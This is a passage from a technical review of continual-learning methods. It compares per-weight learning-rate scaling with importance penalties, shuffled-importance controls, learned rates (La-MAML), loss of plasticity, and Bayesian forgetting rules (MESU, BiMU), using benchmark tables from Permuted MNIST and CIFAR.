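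Aguilar, Zainal and Kavehei (2026), who introduced SynGAP in *Metaplasticity as adaptive gradient preconditioning for incremental learning*, say that it scales gradients in the opposite direction to Adam. Strictly speaking, both methods give a smaller learning rate to weights with larger squared gradients. Adam's division makes step sizes roughly equal across weights, while SynGAP's factor reduces the rate enough that important weights take smaller steps than others. The published update multiplies the raw gradient by this factor and then takes a plain gradient step, so nothing cancels the factor. If Adam were applied after the factor, it would cancel most of the effect.

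This problem affects a penalty less. Adam changes the path the weights take to a compromise between the new task's loss and the penalty, but that compromise is still the point where the total gradient is zero.

With momentum, multiplying a weight's gradients by a constant factor still scales its steps, but movement also carries over from one task to the next. At the common setting of 0.9, the velocity left over from the old task can move a weight by another nine times its last step. A factor reduces this movement if it multiplies the finished step, but not if it multiplies only the new gradients.

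Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can also bypass the protection. AdamW applies it separately from the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.01, a weight with no gradient loses about 10% of its value in 10,000 steps and 63% in 100,000. The rate factor therefore has to be applied to the decay as well. With plain gradient descent, a penalty of λF = 9 would keep the same weight at 99.9% of its old value.

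Some quantities that affect the output have no learning rate to lower. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance in the current batch, and keeps running averages of both for use at test time. These averages drift towards the new task's data even if every weight is frozen, so neither lowering learning rates nor penalizing weight changes prevents the drift.

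Lomonaco and colleagues ran into a related problem on the version of CORe50 with 391 batches, each showing mostly one object. At first, even AR1* did not exceed 16–17% accuracy. The cause was batch normalization, whose statistics are unreliable when a batch contains only similar images. The researchers had initially blamed the lack of other objects in each batch, but AR1* learned successfully once they switched to batch renormalization, which corrects each batch's statistics towards the long-run averages. If the networks in a comparison of protective methods handle normalization differently, an effect this large can easily go unnoticed.

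### The same uncertainties used both ways

Angelini and Bouaynaya (2025) directly compare smaller steps with a penalty in *Dynamic Continual Learning*. They train a Bayesian network, calculating how the weights' uncertainty passes through each layer instead of drawing random weights. After each task, they use the weights' uncertainties in one of two ways. Learning rate adaptation gives the most certain weights the lowest learning rates. Per-parameter Bayesian inference gives those weights the strongest penalty for moving away from the distribution they had after the previous task.

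The table shows results with variance as the measure of uncertainty. All tests are task-incremental. "When learned" is the average accuracy just after each task, calculated from final accuracy and backward transfer. In the last column, the network trains only its output layers after the first task.

| Benchmark | Rates, when learned | Rates, final | Penalty, when learned | Penalty, final | Output layers only, final |
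| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permuted MNIST | 98.2% | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10, two tasks | 91.1% | 90.8% | 89.9% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, five tasks | 92.5% | 92.2% | 89.7% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 77.2% | 76.4% | 75.1% | 69.3% |
| Eight datasets | 78.0% | 77.4% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% |

Rate scaling scored 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than the penalty on all the CIFAR sequences. Most of this lead came from learning new tasks better, not from forgetting less. Angelini and Bouaynaya suggest that these tasks require weights to move away from their earlier values, which the penalty discourages. This fits the derivation, since a penalty, unlike rate scaling, allows a worse result on the new task. On Permuted MNIST, the penalty scored 0.8 points higher, mainly because it reduced forgetting more.

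The networks trained for 250 epochs per task, so short training can't explain why rate scaling forgot so little. Spare capacity is a more likely reason. In a separate test on a fully connected network, about 95% of the weights were so uncertain that removing them had little effect on accuracy. The lowest learning rate, 10⁻¹², also froze the most important weights in practice. Angelini and Bouaynaya acknowledge that both methods were only marginally better than training the output layers alone, except on the mixed CIFAR sequence. Because that baseline did nearly as well, any difference between rates and penalties would be hard to detect.

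The results also call for caution because the paper gives no spread between runs, and its printed formulas assign the highest rates and weakest penalties to the most important weights, the reverse of what the text describes. It also reports much lower scores for UCB than Ebrahimi and colleagues did (60.6% instead of 79.4% on the mixed CIFAR sequence, and 48.4% instead of 84.0% on the eight datasets). The comparison between rates and penalties is more trustworthy than the comparison with other methods, because the rate and penalty versions share a Bayesian framework.

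### Earlier comparisons in the light of the derivation

The derivation suggests explanations for several earlier results, although these are interpretations and not findings of the papers themselves.

AR1* performed equally well with rate scaling and with the penalty it replaced. Lomonaco and colleagues noted that the two rules work differently, but didn't explain why the results were so similar. One likely reason is that training was short. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, which describes the earlier AR1, reports that training typically stopped after two epochs on each batch of data, without waiting for convergence. The other likely reason is that AR1 saved a new copy of the weights after each of the 79 batches, which moved the penalty's anchor each time and made the penalty more like rate scaling. The result therefore doesn't show that the two rules would perform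 equally well over long training on a few large tasks.

Kutalev's own tests are closer to that situation. He trained networks on Permuted MNIST tasks and compared EWC with WVA, measuring importance either by the Fisher information or by the average size of the signal through each connection. The networks retained old tasks about equally well under all four combinations, though slightly worse with WVA than with EWC. Kutalev attributes the difference to WVA's lack of an anchor, which lets important weights drift arbitrarily far, though more slowly than others.

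In a harder test, WVA's accuracy depended heavily on when training stopped. The network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with a single output layer for all ten. Every method forgot badly, but WVA with signal-based importance could reach about 75% accuracy over all the digits if training on the second set stopped at the right moment. Finding that moment required test data from the first set, which a continual learner would not normally have. Leon's method also forgot more with longer training, partly for the same reason.

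In other comparisons, scaling the learning rate led to less forgetting than a penalty did. This was true of MAS-LR on brain scans, though the margin was uncertain, and of SPG against a penalty that used the same importance values. The derivation allows for this because the result depends on how strong each protection is. SPG barely lets its most important weights change, which is closer to freezing them than to cutting their learning rate tenfold, while a weak penalty lets important weights move far from their old values.

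In line with these results, *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues* describes WVA as suited to networks that should keep useful internal features but do not have to preserve their old skills exactly. If an old task must keep its accuracy through training of unknown length, the network needs either a fixed anchor or a learning rate of zero for the important weights.

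## Does it matter which weights are slowed?

Most of the methods so far rely on an estimate of which weights matter for earlier tasks. A sceptic could argue that this estimate adds little, because anything that makes a network change less will make it forget less. Lowering the learning rate equally for all weights might work nearly as well, without the need to compute or store importance estimates. Many of the earlier comparisons, including those for UCB, can't rule this out.

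### How much ordinary training choices achieve

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, made the best-known case of this kind. They approximate the rise in the task 1 loss during training on task 2 as

F₁ ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H₁ Δw ≤ ½ λ₁‖Δw‖²

Here Δw is the change in the weights during task 2, H₁ is the matrix of second derivatives of the task 1 loss, and λ₁ is the steepness of that loss in its steepest direction. With a single weight, this expression becomes the ½c₁(u₂ − u₁)² from the parabola example. A network should therefore forget less if its weights move less, or if training on task 1 ends in a wide, flat valley of the loss. Neither requires knowing how important any particular weight is.

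Stable SGD combines dropout, small batches and a large initial learning rate that falls after every task. It was tested on sequences of 20 tasks, with one pass through each. The replay baseline stored one example per class from each task.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SGD | 44.4% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| EWC | 70.7% | 48.5% | 42.7% |
| Replay | 72.4% | 69.2% | 46.9% |
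| Stable SGD | 80.1% | 70.8% | 59.9% |
| All tasks together | 86.5% | 87.3% | 64.8% |

Stable SGD beat EWC on all three benchmarks without estimating importance, so a weak baseline can make a protective method look much better than it is. But the result doesn't show that slower learning was responsible, because stable SGD had a higher learning rate than plain SGD for the first 11 of the 20 tasks. Its rate started at 0.1 and fell by 20% after each task, while plain SGD used a constant 0.01.

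In a smaller experiment on Permuted MNIST, the researchers used the stable recipe for only one of two tasks:

| Task 1 training | Task 2 training | Steepness λ₁ | Distance moved | Forgetting of task 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | Stable | 2.19 | 73 | 1.6 |
| Stable | Ordinary | 2.21 | 174 | 4.8 |
| Ordinary | Stable | 7.72 | 75 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 7.73 | 178 | 19.4 |

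In this test, how the network learned the old task affected forgetting more than how far the weights moved afterwards. Using the recipe only for task 2 more than halved the distance the weights moved, but reduced forgetting by only about a third. Using it only for task 1 reduced forgetting by three quarters, even though the weights moved almost as far as without it. The upper bound would rank these two cases in the opposite order, because it assumes that all the movement is in the steepest direction.

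EWC also improved with the stable recipe, from 48.5% to 61.4% on Rotated MNIST, but stayed below stable SGD's 70.8%. This doesn't show that importance estimates do harm, because the two runs may have used different settings. The stable SGD figure matches the one in the main comparison, which used different dropout and decay settings from the EWC run. In the EWC run, the learning rate fell by 35% after each task, so by task 20 it was 0.03% of its initial value.

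### What a lower rate costs

A shared rate that keeps falling does prevent forgetting, but largely by preventing learning. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, trained a network on ten Split CIFAR-100 tasks with three schedules: a constant rate, a rate that decays within each task and then restarts, and a rate that decays through the whole sequence. Under continuous decay, the rate at step t of task τ is

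η = c / ((τ − 1)N + t + 1)

where N is the number of steps per task and t starts at 0. With N = 3,550, which they used in one experiment, the rates in task 2 add up to 8% of the total in task 1, and those in task 10 to 1.2%. Continuous decay kept forgetting close to zero but gave the lowest average accuracy of the three schedules.

Their theory predicts the low forgetting. One term in their upper bound grows in proportion to N with a constant rate, levels off with a decay that restarts, and shrinks as 1/N with continuous decay. The bound doesn't cover how well the network learns new tasks. Zheng and colleagues also tested GEM, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method for removing the part of each gradient that would raise the loss on stored examples. GEM gave the best results under the other two schedules but made little difference under continuous decay, when the network was hardly learning and GEM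 had little to correct.

Robot-control models show the same trade-off between retaining old tasks and learning new ones. In *RECALL* (2026), fine-tuning at a low learning rate kept success on old tasks at 91.2%, but reached only 34.4% on the tasks with new training data. Replaying all the old data reached 49.2% on those tasks. EWC also protected old behaviour but limited new learning, so weighting by importance did not remove the trade-off. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that a low learning rate reduced forgetting in a language model only by reducing how much it newly learned.

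Low forgetting alone is therefore not evidence that a method has chosen the right weights. The method must also learn new tasks better than a network that forgets just as little but slows all weights equally.

### A hidden weight that records importance

Laborieux and colleagues ran controls to test whether it matters which weights are slowed. Their networks are binarized, so each weight used to make predictions is either −1 or +1. For each one, training also keeps a hidden weight W, a real number whose sign gives the binary weight. Each step computes the gradient with the binary weights but updates the hidden ones, so a binary weight flips only when its W crosses zero.

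Laborieux and colleagues treat the size of W as a record of importance, an idea they took from the cascade model. If a step would move W towards zero, they multiply it by

f(W) = 1 − tanh²(m·W)

Steps that move a weight away from zero keep their full size. With m = 1.35, the value used in the main tests, the factor f is 0.65 when W is 0.5, 0.24 when W is 1, and 0.02 when W is 2. The rule needs no separate importance score. Adam doesn't cancel f because f multiplies the step after Adam has computed it.

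The parabolic loss ½c(b − u)², where b is the binary weight, shows why W can measure importance. If u = 1.5, the best b is +1, but the slope there is still −0.5c, so every step pushes W further from zero although b stays at +1. If u = 0.5, the slope is positive at b = +1 and negative at b = −1, so W keeps crossing zero. Flipping b from +1 to −1 raises the loss by 3c in the first case and by only c in the second. The researchers proved a general version of this for losses whose curvature doesn't link different weights. They also checked it on a network trained on MNIST, where flipping weights whose W was further from zero raised the loss more.

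This reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary networks, where an important weight settles at its best value instead of growing without limit. When the researchers applied the same rule to a network with ordinary weights, the network could keep at most three permuted MNIST tasks above 90% accuracy.

### Shuffled importance and a uniform cut

The main experiment trained a binarized network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units on six permuted MNIST tasks. It included two controls:

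- Random importance uses EWC's importance values but shuffles them among the weights. The penalty has the same mixture of strengths, attached to the wrong weights.
- The uniform cut divides every weight's learning rate by ten at each new task. This schedule worked best of those the researchers tried.

The table shows accuracy after the sixth task.

| Task | No protection | Random importance | Uniform cut | EWC | Hidden-weight rule |
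| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.2% | 29.0% | 71.1% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 29.0% | 87.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 32.7% | 86.1% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 35.1% | 63.7% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 47.7% | 75.1% | 96.8% | 96.7% |
| 6 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Average | 24.3% | 45.1% | 79.5% | 96.9% | 96.9% |

On this benchmark, slowing the right weights improved both retention and new learning compared with slowing all weights equally. The uniform cut in learning rate recovered about three quarters of the gap in average accuracy between no protection and EWC, and it did far better than shuffled importance. But its average accuracy remained 17 points below both EWC and the hidden-weight rule, and it learned the last task less well.

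The shuffled control gives the clearest evidence that the choice of weights matters, because it changes only which weights are protected. Accuracy on the first task fell from 96.8% to 29.0%. However, the sixth task still reached 96.8%, so the shuffled penalty hardly restricted learning, and a stronger one might have protected old tasks better. The researchers also shuffled only the importance values in a penalty, not the factors in their own rule.

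Lowering the learning rate equally for all weights may have worked better here than it would in an ordinary network. A hidden weight close to zero can change sign after a few tiny steps, while a large one needs many, so even a shared low rate mainly keeps the connections with large hidden weights from changing. This may explain how the network reached 93.9% on the sixth task at a rate 100,000 times lower than on the first.

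The network also had plenty of spare capacity. After one task, about ten million of the 16.8 million hidden weights in the second layer were still near zero and free to change. Every method also had separate batch normalization settings for each task, so the tests used task boundaries even though the hidden-weight rule doesn't.

### Smaller networks and streams of data

When the researchers extended the sequence to ten tasks and varied the hidden layers from 512 to 4,096 units, EWC performed better than their rule, especially in the smaller networks. Average accuracy fell because too many weights had become hard to change, leaving the network unable to learn new tasks.

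The rule also worked on less artificial sequences of tasks. A network that learned MNIST and then Fashion-MNIST came close to the accuracy of training on each separately. For class-incremental tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the researchers split each dataset's classes into two groups and used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. With the rule, the network retained much of what it had learned about the first group, but accuracy stayed below that of training on both groups together.

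Stream learning was the test best suited to a rule that doesn't use task boundaries. The network learned a single task from successive portions of the data and never saw earlier portions again. The researchers split Fashion-MNIST into 60 portions of 1,000 images, each with all ten classes, and trained for 20 epochs on each. The protected network matched the accuracy of an unprotected one trained on the whole dataset at once. On CIFAR-10, split into 20 portions, it fell short of full-data accuracy but came closer than the unprotected network did. All portions shared the same normalization settings, so the network had no signal of where one portion ended and the next began.

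These results are weaker evidence that the choice of weights matters. The researchers note that their rule acts partly as a learning rate decay, since it gradually leaves fewer weights able to flip. On the full Fashion-MNIST dataset, the unprotected network reached 88.8% with an ordinary decay schedule, the same as the protected one. They didn't report results for that schedule on the stream, so lowering the learning rate equally for all weights might explain some of the benefit there too.

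### Learning how to update each weight

*Meta Continual Learning* (Vuorio, Cho and colleagues, 2018) trains a second, very small network to produce each weight's update, instead of calculating learning rates from an importance formula. For each weight, this small network receives the current gradient, the current value, the value after the previous task and the previous task's average squared gradient. It is trained on practice tasks that resemble the real ones, to minimize the combined loss on the previous and current tasks. During the real sequence, it no longer needs examples from old tasks.

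The results were mixed. On three permuted MNIST tasks, the predictor reached 95.5%, the same as well-tuned SGD and below EWC's 98.2%. On digits 0 to 4 followed by 5 to 9, with a single output layer for all ten, it reached 82.3%, compared with 71.3% for tuned SGD and 52.7% for EWC. The baseline figures came from another paper. The predictor had also been trained on permuted digits split in the same way, which gave it information that the other methods lacked, so the tests don't show whether it would work on unfamiliar kinds of task.

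Gupta, Yadav and Paull (2020), in *La-MAML*, learn the rates during the real sequence, using a small replay buffer. For each batch of new data, the method does the following:

1. It copies the weights and takes several trial steps on the new examples, using each weight's own rate αᵢ. Let Sᵢ be the sum of weight i's gradients over these steps.
2. It computes the gradient Gᵢ of the loss on new and stored examples together, at the point where the trial steps ended.
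3. It updates the rate: αᵢ ← αᵢ + ηGᵢSᵢ.
4. It returns to the original weights and updates them: θᵢ ← θᵢ − max(0, αᵢ)·Gᵢ.

Step 3 is gradient descent on the rate. The trial steps moved weight i by −αᵢSᵢ, so if the gradients along the way are treated as fixed, a slightly higher rate would have changed the combined loss in proportion to −GᵢSᵢ. Suppose Sᵢ = 2 and η = 0.1. If Gᵢ is 0.5, moving further in the same direction would lower the combined loss, and the rate rises by 0.1. If Gᵢ is −0.5, the weight has moved too far, and the rate falls by 0.1. A weight stops changing when its rate drops below zero, but the original rule lets the rate recover later, so the protection is temporary.

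Gupta and colleagues tested on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100 and 40 from TinyImageNet. Each task had five classes, and the model was given the task's identity. The buffer held two images per class, for a total of 200 on CIFAR-100 and 400 on TinyImageNet. The table gives final accuracy with up to ten passes through each task.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | 59.7% | 48.2% |
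| Replay with learned rates | 67.2% | 54.8% |
| Trial steps with one shared rate | 65.4% | 61.9% |
| Learned rates in the trial steps only | 67.1% | 65.4% |
| La-MAML, learned rates throughout | 70.1% | 67.0% |
| All tasks together | 85.6% | 77.1% |

The comparison with one shared rate is fairly good evidence that it matters which weights are slowed, because the researchers tuned the shared-rate version's settings. Learned rates added about 5 points on both datasets, while the trial steps added 6 and 14 points over replay. On three MNIST benchmarks, learned rates changed results by about a point or less. *Reproducibility Report* (2021) also concluded from its own ablations that learned rates and their use in the final weight update each contribute. But the shared rate stayed constant, whereas learned rates can fall across the whole network over time, so some of the gain may come from a better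 schedule.

This approach uses more memory and computation than an importance formula. It stores a learning rate for each weight and some old examples, and it takes several trial steps in a row on each batch (five in the image tests) before the real update. La-MAML took longer to train than plain replay, but only about a fifth as long as MER, an earlier method that combines replay with meta-learning (learning how to learn).

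### Do the exact rates matter?

In *Learning where to learn*, von Oswald, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that many of the learned rates in La-MAML end at zero, and asked whether the differences among the nonzero rates were useful. They replaced each learned rate with an on/off switch and gave all the active weights the same rate.

| Benchmark | Learned rates | Learned switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
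| Rotated MNIST | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Permuted MNIST, 20 tasks | 74.3% | 76.9% |
| Permuted MNIST, 100 tasks | 48.5% | 50.8% |

The switches matched or slightly beat the graded rates in accuracy, though the network forgot a little more with them on both versions of Permuted MNIST. Part of the difference may arise because, in the published La-MAML code, unlike in the rule above, a rate that fell below zero could never recover, while the switches could turn back on. Still, the results suggest that choosing which weights can change matters more than setting their exact rates.

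von Oswald and colleagues found the same pattern when tasks could switch at any moment and return later. They scored the network on each new example before it learned from it, so fast relearning counted as well as memory. When tasks switched 10% of the time, accuracy rose from 83.3% with no selection of weights to 86.3% with switches and 86.1% with graded rates. Zeno and colleagues' Bayesian gradient descent reached 63.4%.

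Graded rates may be more useful in larger networks. When a deeper network had to learn new image classes from five examples each, it reached 73.0% accuracy with graded rates and 70.0% with switches. But that test measured fast learning, not forgetting.

Selection also became less necessary as the networks grew. On Rotated MNIST, wider hidden layers reduced the share of blocked weights, eventually to zero, while final accuracy rose. With enough spare capacity, tasks interfere so little that choosing weights helps less. Laborieux and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their large network had no replay buffer to keep its updates compatible with old tasks and still forgot almost everything without protection.

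### When importance is hard to estimate

Which weights change can affect forgetting more than how far they move on average. In *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt*, Saqib, Saleem and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline parts of the uterus in MRI scans and then tumours in PET/CT scans. They let either its middle layers, a wider region or nearly the whole network change. The average movement per trainable weight was similar in each case, but the Dice score on the first task dropped by about 0, 0.271 and 0.638 respectively. When nearly the whole network could change, lowering the shared learning rate by 20% reduced the average movement by 16% but left forgetting unchanged.

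This is evidence against a small uniform cut, but it doesn't clearly support importance estimates. The larger regions contain more weights, so their total movement was greater. The middle layers preserved the old task but barely learned the new one, with a Dice score of 0.280 on tumours, compared with 0.834 for the largest region.

Importance estimates can also be too noisy to use as they are. *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (2026) argues for moving each weight's importance part of the way towards its layer's average. With a shrinkage of 0.5 and a layer average of 1, an importance of 10 becomes 5.5 and an importance of 0 becomes 0.5. This is a compromise between protecting weights according to their importance and protecting all weights in a layer equally. The paper first produced this shrinkage through random links that spread importance between units. Links that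 depended on the units' activity did worse.

Importance scores helped in AdaHAT. Wang and colleagues tested a version that treated every connection as equally important to all earlier tasks, and it did worse than the full method. The two behaved similarly once the importance scores no longer distinguished well between connections.

*Affect and Effect* trained networks to recognize emotions from recordings of brain activity, one person after another, then tested them on someone new. No importance-based penalty consistently did better than ordinary training. With ordinary training, changing only the order of the training subjects made the F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, vary between 0.17 and 0.30. Penalties also give the earliest subjects more influence, because the network is freest to change when it learns from them.

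The case for choosing weights by importance is therefore strongest for clearly separate tasks like Permuted MNIST, where the importance estimates are informative and the network can learn new tasks with its other weights. Rate scaling on harder tasks still lacks an important control. *ADEPT* (2025), a method for language models, gives important weights lower rates while keeping the average rate fixed, which separates the choice of weights from the overall amount of slowing. A direct test would also shuffle those rates among the weights of each layer, then compare the original and shuffled versions with a well-tuned schedule shared by all weights, at equal accuracy on new tasks.

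## Does the network stay able to learn?

If importance only accumulates, every weight's learning rate falls towards zero over a long sequence of tasks. Researchers call this failure catastrophic remembering, because the network protects so much old knowledge that it can no longer learn anything new. Suppose each task adds 1 to a weight's importance Ω, and its learning rate is multiplied by 1/(1 + Ω). The weight then learns at 9% of its normal rate after 10 tasks and at 0.5% after 200.

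A falling learning rate does no harm while the data stay the same. It is the best possible schedule for the one-number Bayesian learner described earlier, but only because the true value never changes. If that value jumps after 100 observations, the estimate needs 101 more to move halfway to the new value, and if it jumps after 10,000, the estimate needs 10,001 more.

### Networks can lose plasticity without any protection

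A network can stop learning even when nothing protects its weights. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) found that standard deep networks, trained on one task after another, eventually learned new tasks little better than shallow networks. Many of their units had become dormant, overcommitted or too similar to one another. This loss of learning ability was often severe over many tasks but could be absent over a few, so most continual learning tests, which use short sequences of tasks, may not reveal it.

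Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained one network with Adam on a long series of Permuted MNIST tasks, and another that restarted from fresh random weights at every task. The restarted network did about equally well throughout, so the later tasks were no harder than the early ones. The network that never restarted learned more and more slowly and ended up doing much worse than the restarted one.

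Catastrophic remembering and dormant units need different remedies. In catastrophic remembering, the method has protected too many weights. The gradients still point towards a solution, but the learning rates are too small for the weights to reach it. Dormant units occur in networks that use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If that happens for every example, the gradient for the unit's incoming weights is also zero, so raising their learning rates changes nothing.

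### A memory of the last N batches

MESU (metaplasticity from synaptic uncertainty) is designed to forget, which lets it avoid catastrophic remembering. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues describe it in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, which came out as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Communications* that October. Like Bayesian gradient descent, MESU keeps a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every weight, and needs no task boundaries.

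Ordinary Bayesian updating adds the evidence from each new batch to the evidence from all earlier ones. MESU aims for the distribution that the last N batches alone would give. Each update therefore has to add the newest batch and remove the oldest, whose data are no longer available. To get around this, the method assumes that all the batches in the window contributed equally, and removes 1/N of the accumulated evidence. The researchers acknowledge that real tasks differ in size and difficulty, so the assumption may not hold. It leads to two rules:

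σ ← σ − ½σ² · ∂C/∂σ + σ(σ₀² − σ²) / (2Nσ₀²)

μ ← μ − σ² · ∂C/∂μ + σ²(μ₀ − μ) / (Nσ₀²)

Here C is the loss on the current batch, averaged over random draws of the weights, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior. The network learns from the batch through the terms containing C, with the variance σ² as the learning rate for μ. The terms containing N cause forgetting by moving μ and σ back towards the prior. When N is infinite, these terms vanish and, for small updates, MESU becomes the same as diagonal FOO-VB.

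The effect on plasticity is easier to see in the precision, 1/σ², which measures how certain the network is of a weight. If the loss on each batch has steepness c, the rule for σ becomes, for small steps,

1/σ² ← 1/σ² + c − (1/N)(1/σ² − 1/σ₀²)

Each batch adds c, and removes 1/N of the certainty that exceeds the prior's. The two effects balance at

σ² = 1 / (Nc + 1/σ₀²)

which is above zero for any finite N. With an infinite N, the precision grows by c at every batch, so after t batches the variance is about 1/(ct) and keeps shrinking. The table shows both cases for c = 0.01 and σ₀ = 1.

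| Batches | Variance, infinite N | Variance, N = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.091 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.091 |

The drawback of this plasticity appears when later tasks stop using the weight and c drops to zero. Over the next 4,000 batches, the weight's variance climbs from 0.091 to 0.85. If the prior mean is zero, the weight's mean also shrinks to 17% of its old value, even though no new task has overwritten it. Each update removes a fixed fraction of the old evidence, so the evidence fades gradually instead of dropping out at the end of the window. After N more batches, a batch still counts for 37% as much as it did at first.

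### Two hundred tasks with 50 hidden units

The main test trained a network with a single layer of 50 hidden units on 200 Permuted MNIST tasks, using each image once. N was 300,000 images, or about five tasks. The figures below come from the preprint of *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*. The last column, calculated from the paper's rigidity score, compares how well the network learned the 200th task with how well it learned the first.

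| Method | Task boundaries | Accuracy on last five tasks | Gap between first and last task, when learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MESU | no | 91.37% | 0.4 points |
| Online EWC | yes | 88.50% | 2.1 points |
| SI | yes | 86.96% | 3.7 points |
| FOO-VB, diagonal | no | 68.66% | 26.2 points |
| EWC, updated at every image | no | 65.73% | 1.5 points |
| Plain SGD | no | 55.36% | 1.7 points |

Plain SGD learned the last task almost as well as the first, but forgot the tasks just before it. FOO-VB, which is meant to retain every task, could learn a new one to only about 70% by the end. FOO-VB is essentially MESU without the forgetting terms, so this is good evidence that those terms keep a small network able to learn.

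MESU's lead over online EWC is less informative. The researchers set MESU's window to about five tasks and then measured accuracy on the last five, whereas they tuned online EWC and SI on the first ten tasks of the sequence. Online EWC also forgets, because it reduces the importance of old tasks each time a new one arrives. MESU's results do clearly show that a network can perform at least as well without information about where tasks begin.

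MESU's gain on recent tasks came at the expense of older ones. According to the published version, FOO-VB had a higher average accuracy than MESU over all 200 tasks. So if every past task matters equally, FOO-VB is the better method here, even though it is rigid and doesn't learn new tasks well.

The best window depends on the width of the network. Narrow networks were most accurate on the last five tasks with a window of about five tasks, and longer windows lowered their accuracy. Wider networks benefited from windows of 20 tasks or more before catastrophic remembering began.

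Catastrophic remembering can happen without new tasks. When the researchers trained on ordinary MNIST for 1,000 epochs, the variances under FOO-VB collapsed because it treats repeated images as new evidence, while MESU's variances levelled off. This collapse also affects whether a network can recognize unfamiliar inputs. After the 200 tasks, the researchers tested how well each network's uncertainty separated digits from clothing images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, MESU scored 0.95 and FOO-VB 0.61.

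### Tasks that return in pieces

The same researchers trained a deeper network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100, with a separate output layer for every task. MESU had the highest average accuracy, ahead of EWC, SI and Adam, and it beat EWC and SI on eight of the 11 tasks. Adam had the highest accuracy only on the final task.

They then cut each task into as many as 16 parts and trained the network on one part of every task before moving to the next part of each. EWC and SI did much worse, because they computed importance at boundaries that no longer separated one task from another. MESU still scored 2 to 17 percentage points higher than Adam. The researchers had chosen the strengths of EWC and SI using undivided tasks, so retuning them might have narrowed the gap.

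The researchers set N to 500,000 in this experiment but also multiplied the updates by extra learning rates, 5 for μ and 66 for σ, so N doesn't directly give the number of remembered batches. With the extra rate, σ adapts faster, over about 7,600 batches, roughly half the length of training on CIFAR-10. With only 11 tasks, the experiment mainly tests forgetting. So does a test on animal photographs, where each of four tasks brought new species from the same five families. After three tasks, accuracy on the first was 93% with MESU and 72% with plain SGD.

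### A thousand tasks with binary weights

BiMU, the binary-weight method from Cottart and colleagues, limits its memory in the same way. The number λ that it stores for each weight makes the weight +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2λ)). This is 99.75% at λ = 3, so a weight at that value hardly ever changes sign. BiMU updates λ by

λ ← λ − η · [g + (λ − λ₀) / (N cosh²λ)]

1/η = 1/α_max + 1/cosh²λ + 2g · tanh λ + 2|g|

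where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to λ, and λ₀ is the prior value. The last two terms of the second formula are what make a nearly certain weight easy to reinforce but hard to reverse. The pull towards λ₀ depends on 1/cosh²λ, which is the weight's variance. This factor is 0.42 at λ = 1 but only 0.01 at λ = 3, so the pull has to restrain a weight before it becomes nearly certain.

The test used 1,000 Permuted MNIST tasks and a network with 100 hidden units, which again saw each image once. BayesBiNN is a Bayesian method for binary weights with no forgetting term, and the hidden-weight rule comes from Laborieux and colleagues. The last column, again calculated from a rigidity score, shows how far accuracy on the newest task had dropped below the method's best.

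| Method | Weights | Accuracy on last five tasks | Drop on newest task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MESU | real | 91.7% | 0.4 points |
| BiMU | binary | 90.3% | 0.7 points |
| Online EWC | real | 81.8% | 15.1 points |
| SI | real | 74.4% | 19.6 points |
| Plain SGD | real | 66.6% | 2.3 points |
| BayesBiNN | binary | 41.1% | 49.0 points |
| Binary weights, no protection | binary | 29.4% | 10.7 points |
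| Hidden-weight rule | binary | 10.3% | 61.0 points |

Online EWC and SI could still learn new tasks fairly well over 200 tasks, but were clearly less able to by the thousandth. Tuning may be part of the reason, because the researchers chose every method's settings on ten tasks, and a protection strength that works for ten can be too high for 1,000. The hidden-weight rule ended at chance accuracy, but with so few units and one image at a time, it reached only 71% even on a single task.

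BiMU stays able to learn by forgetting almost everything it learned on earlier tasks. Its backward transfer was −82 percentage points, which leaves its average accuracy on old tasks not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The hidden-weight rule had the best backward transfer of the binary methods, at −0.1 points, because it had learned very little to begin with.

Cottart and colleagues varied N over 100 tasks to see how much the pull towards the prior contributes:

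| N | Accuracy on last five tasks |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 27.1% |
| 400 | 73.5% |
| 700 | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 89.1% |
| 1,900 | 86.6% |
| 100,000 | 83.7% |

BiMU still did much better than BayesBiNN's 67.9% at N = 100,000, where the pull is negligible, so much of its advantage probably comes from its step size. Too much forgetting did far more harm than too little. Replacing the activation function the researchers designed with the standard one for binary networks lowered BiMU's accuracy at N = 700 from 90.3% to 81.8%, a larger change than removing the pull caused.

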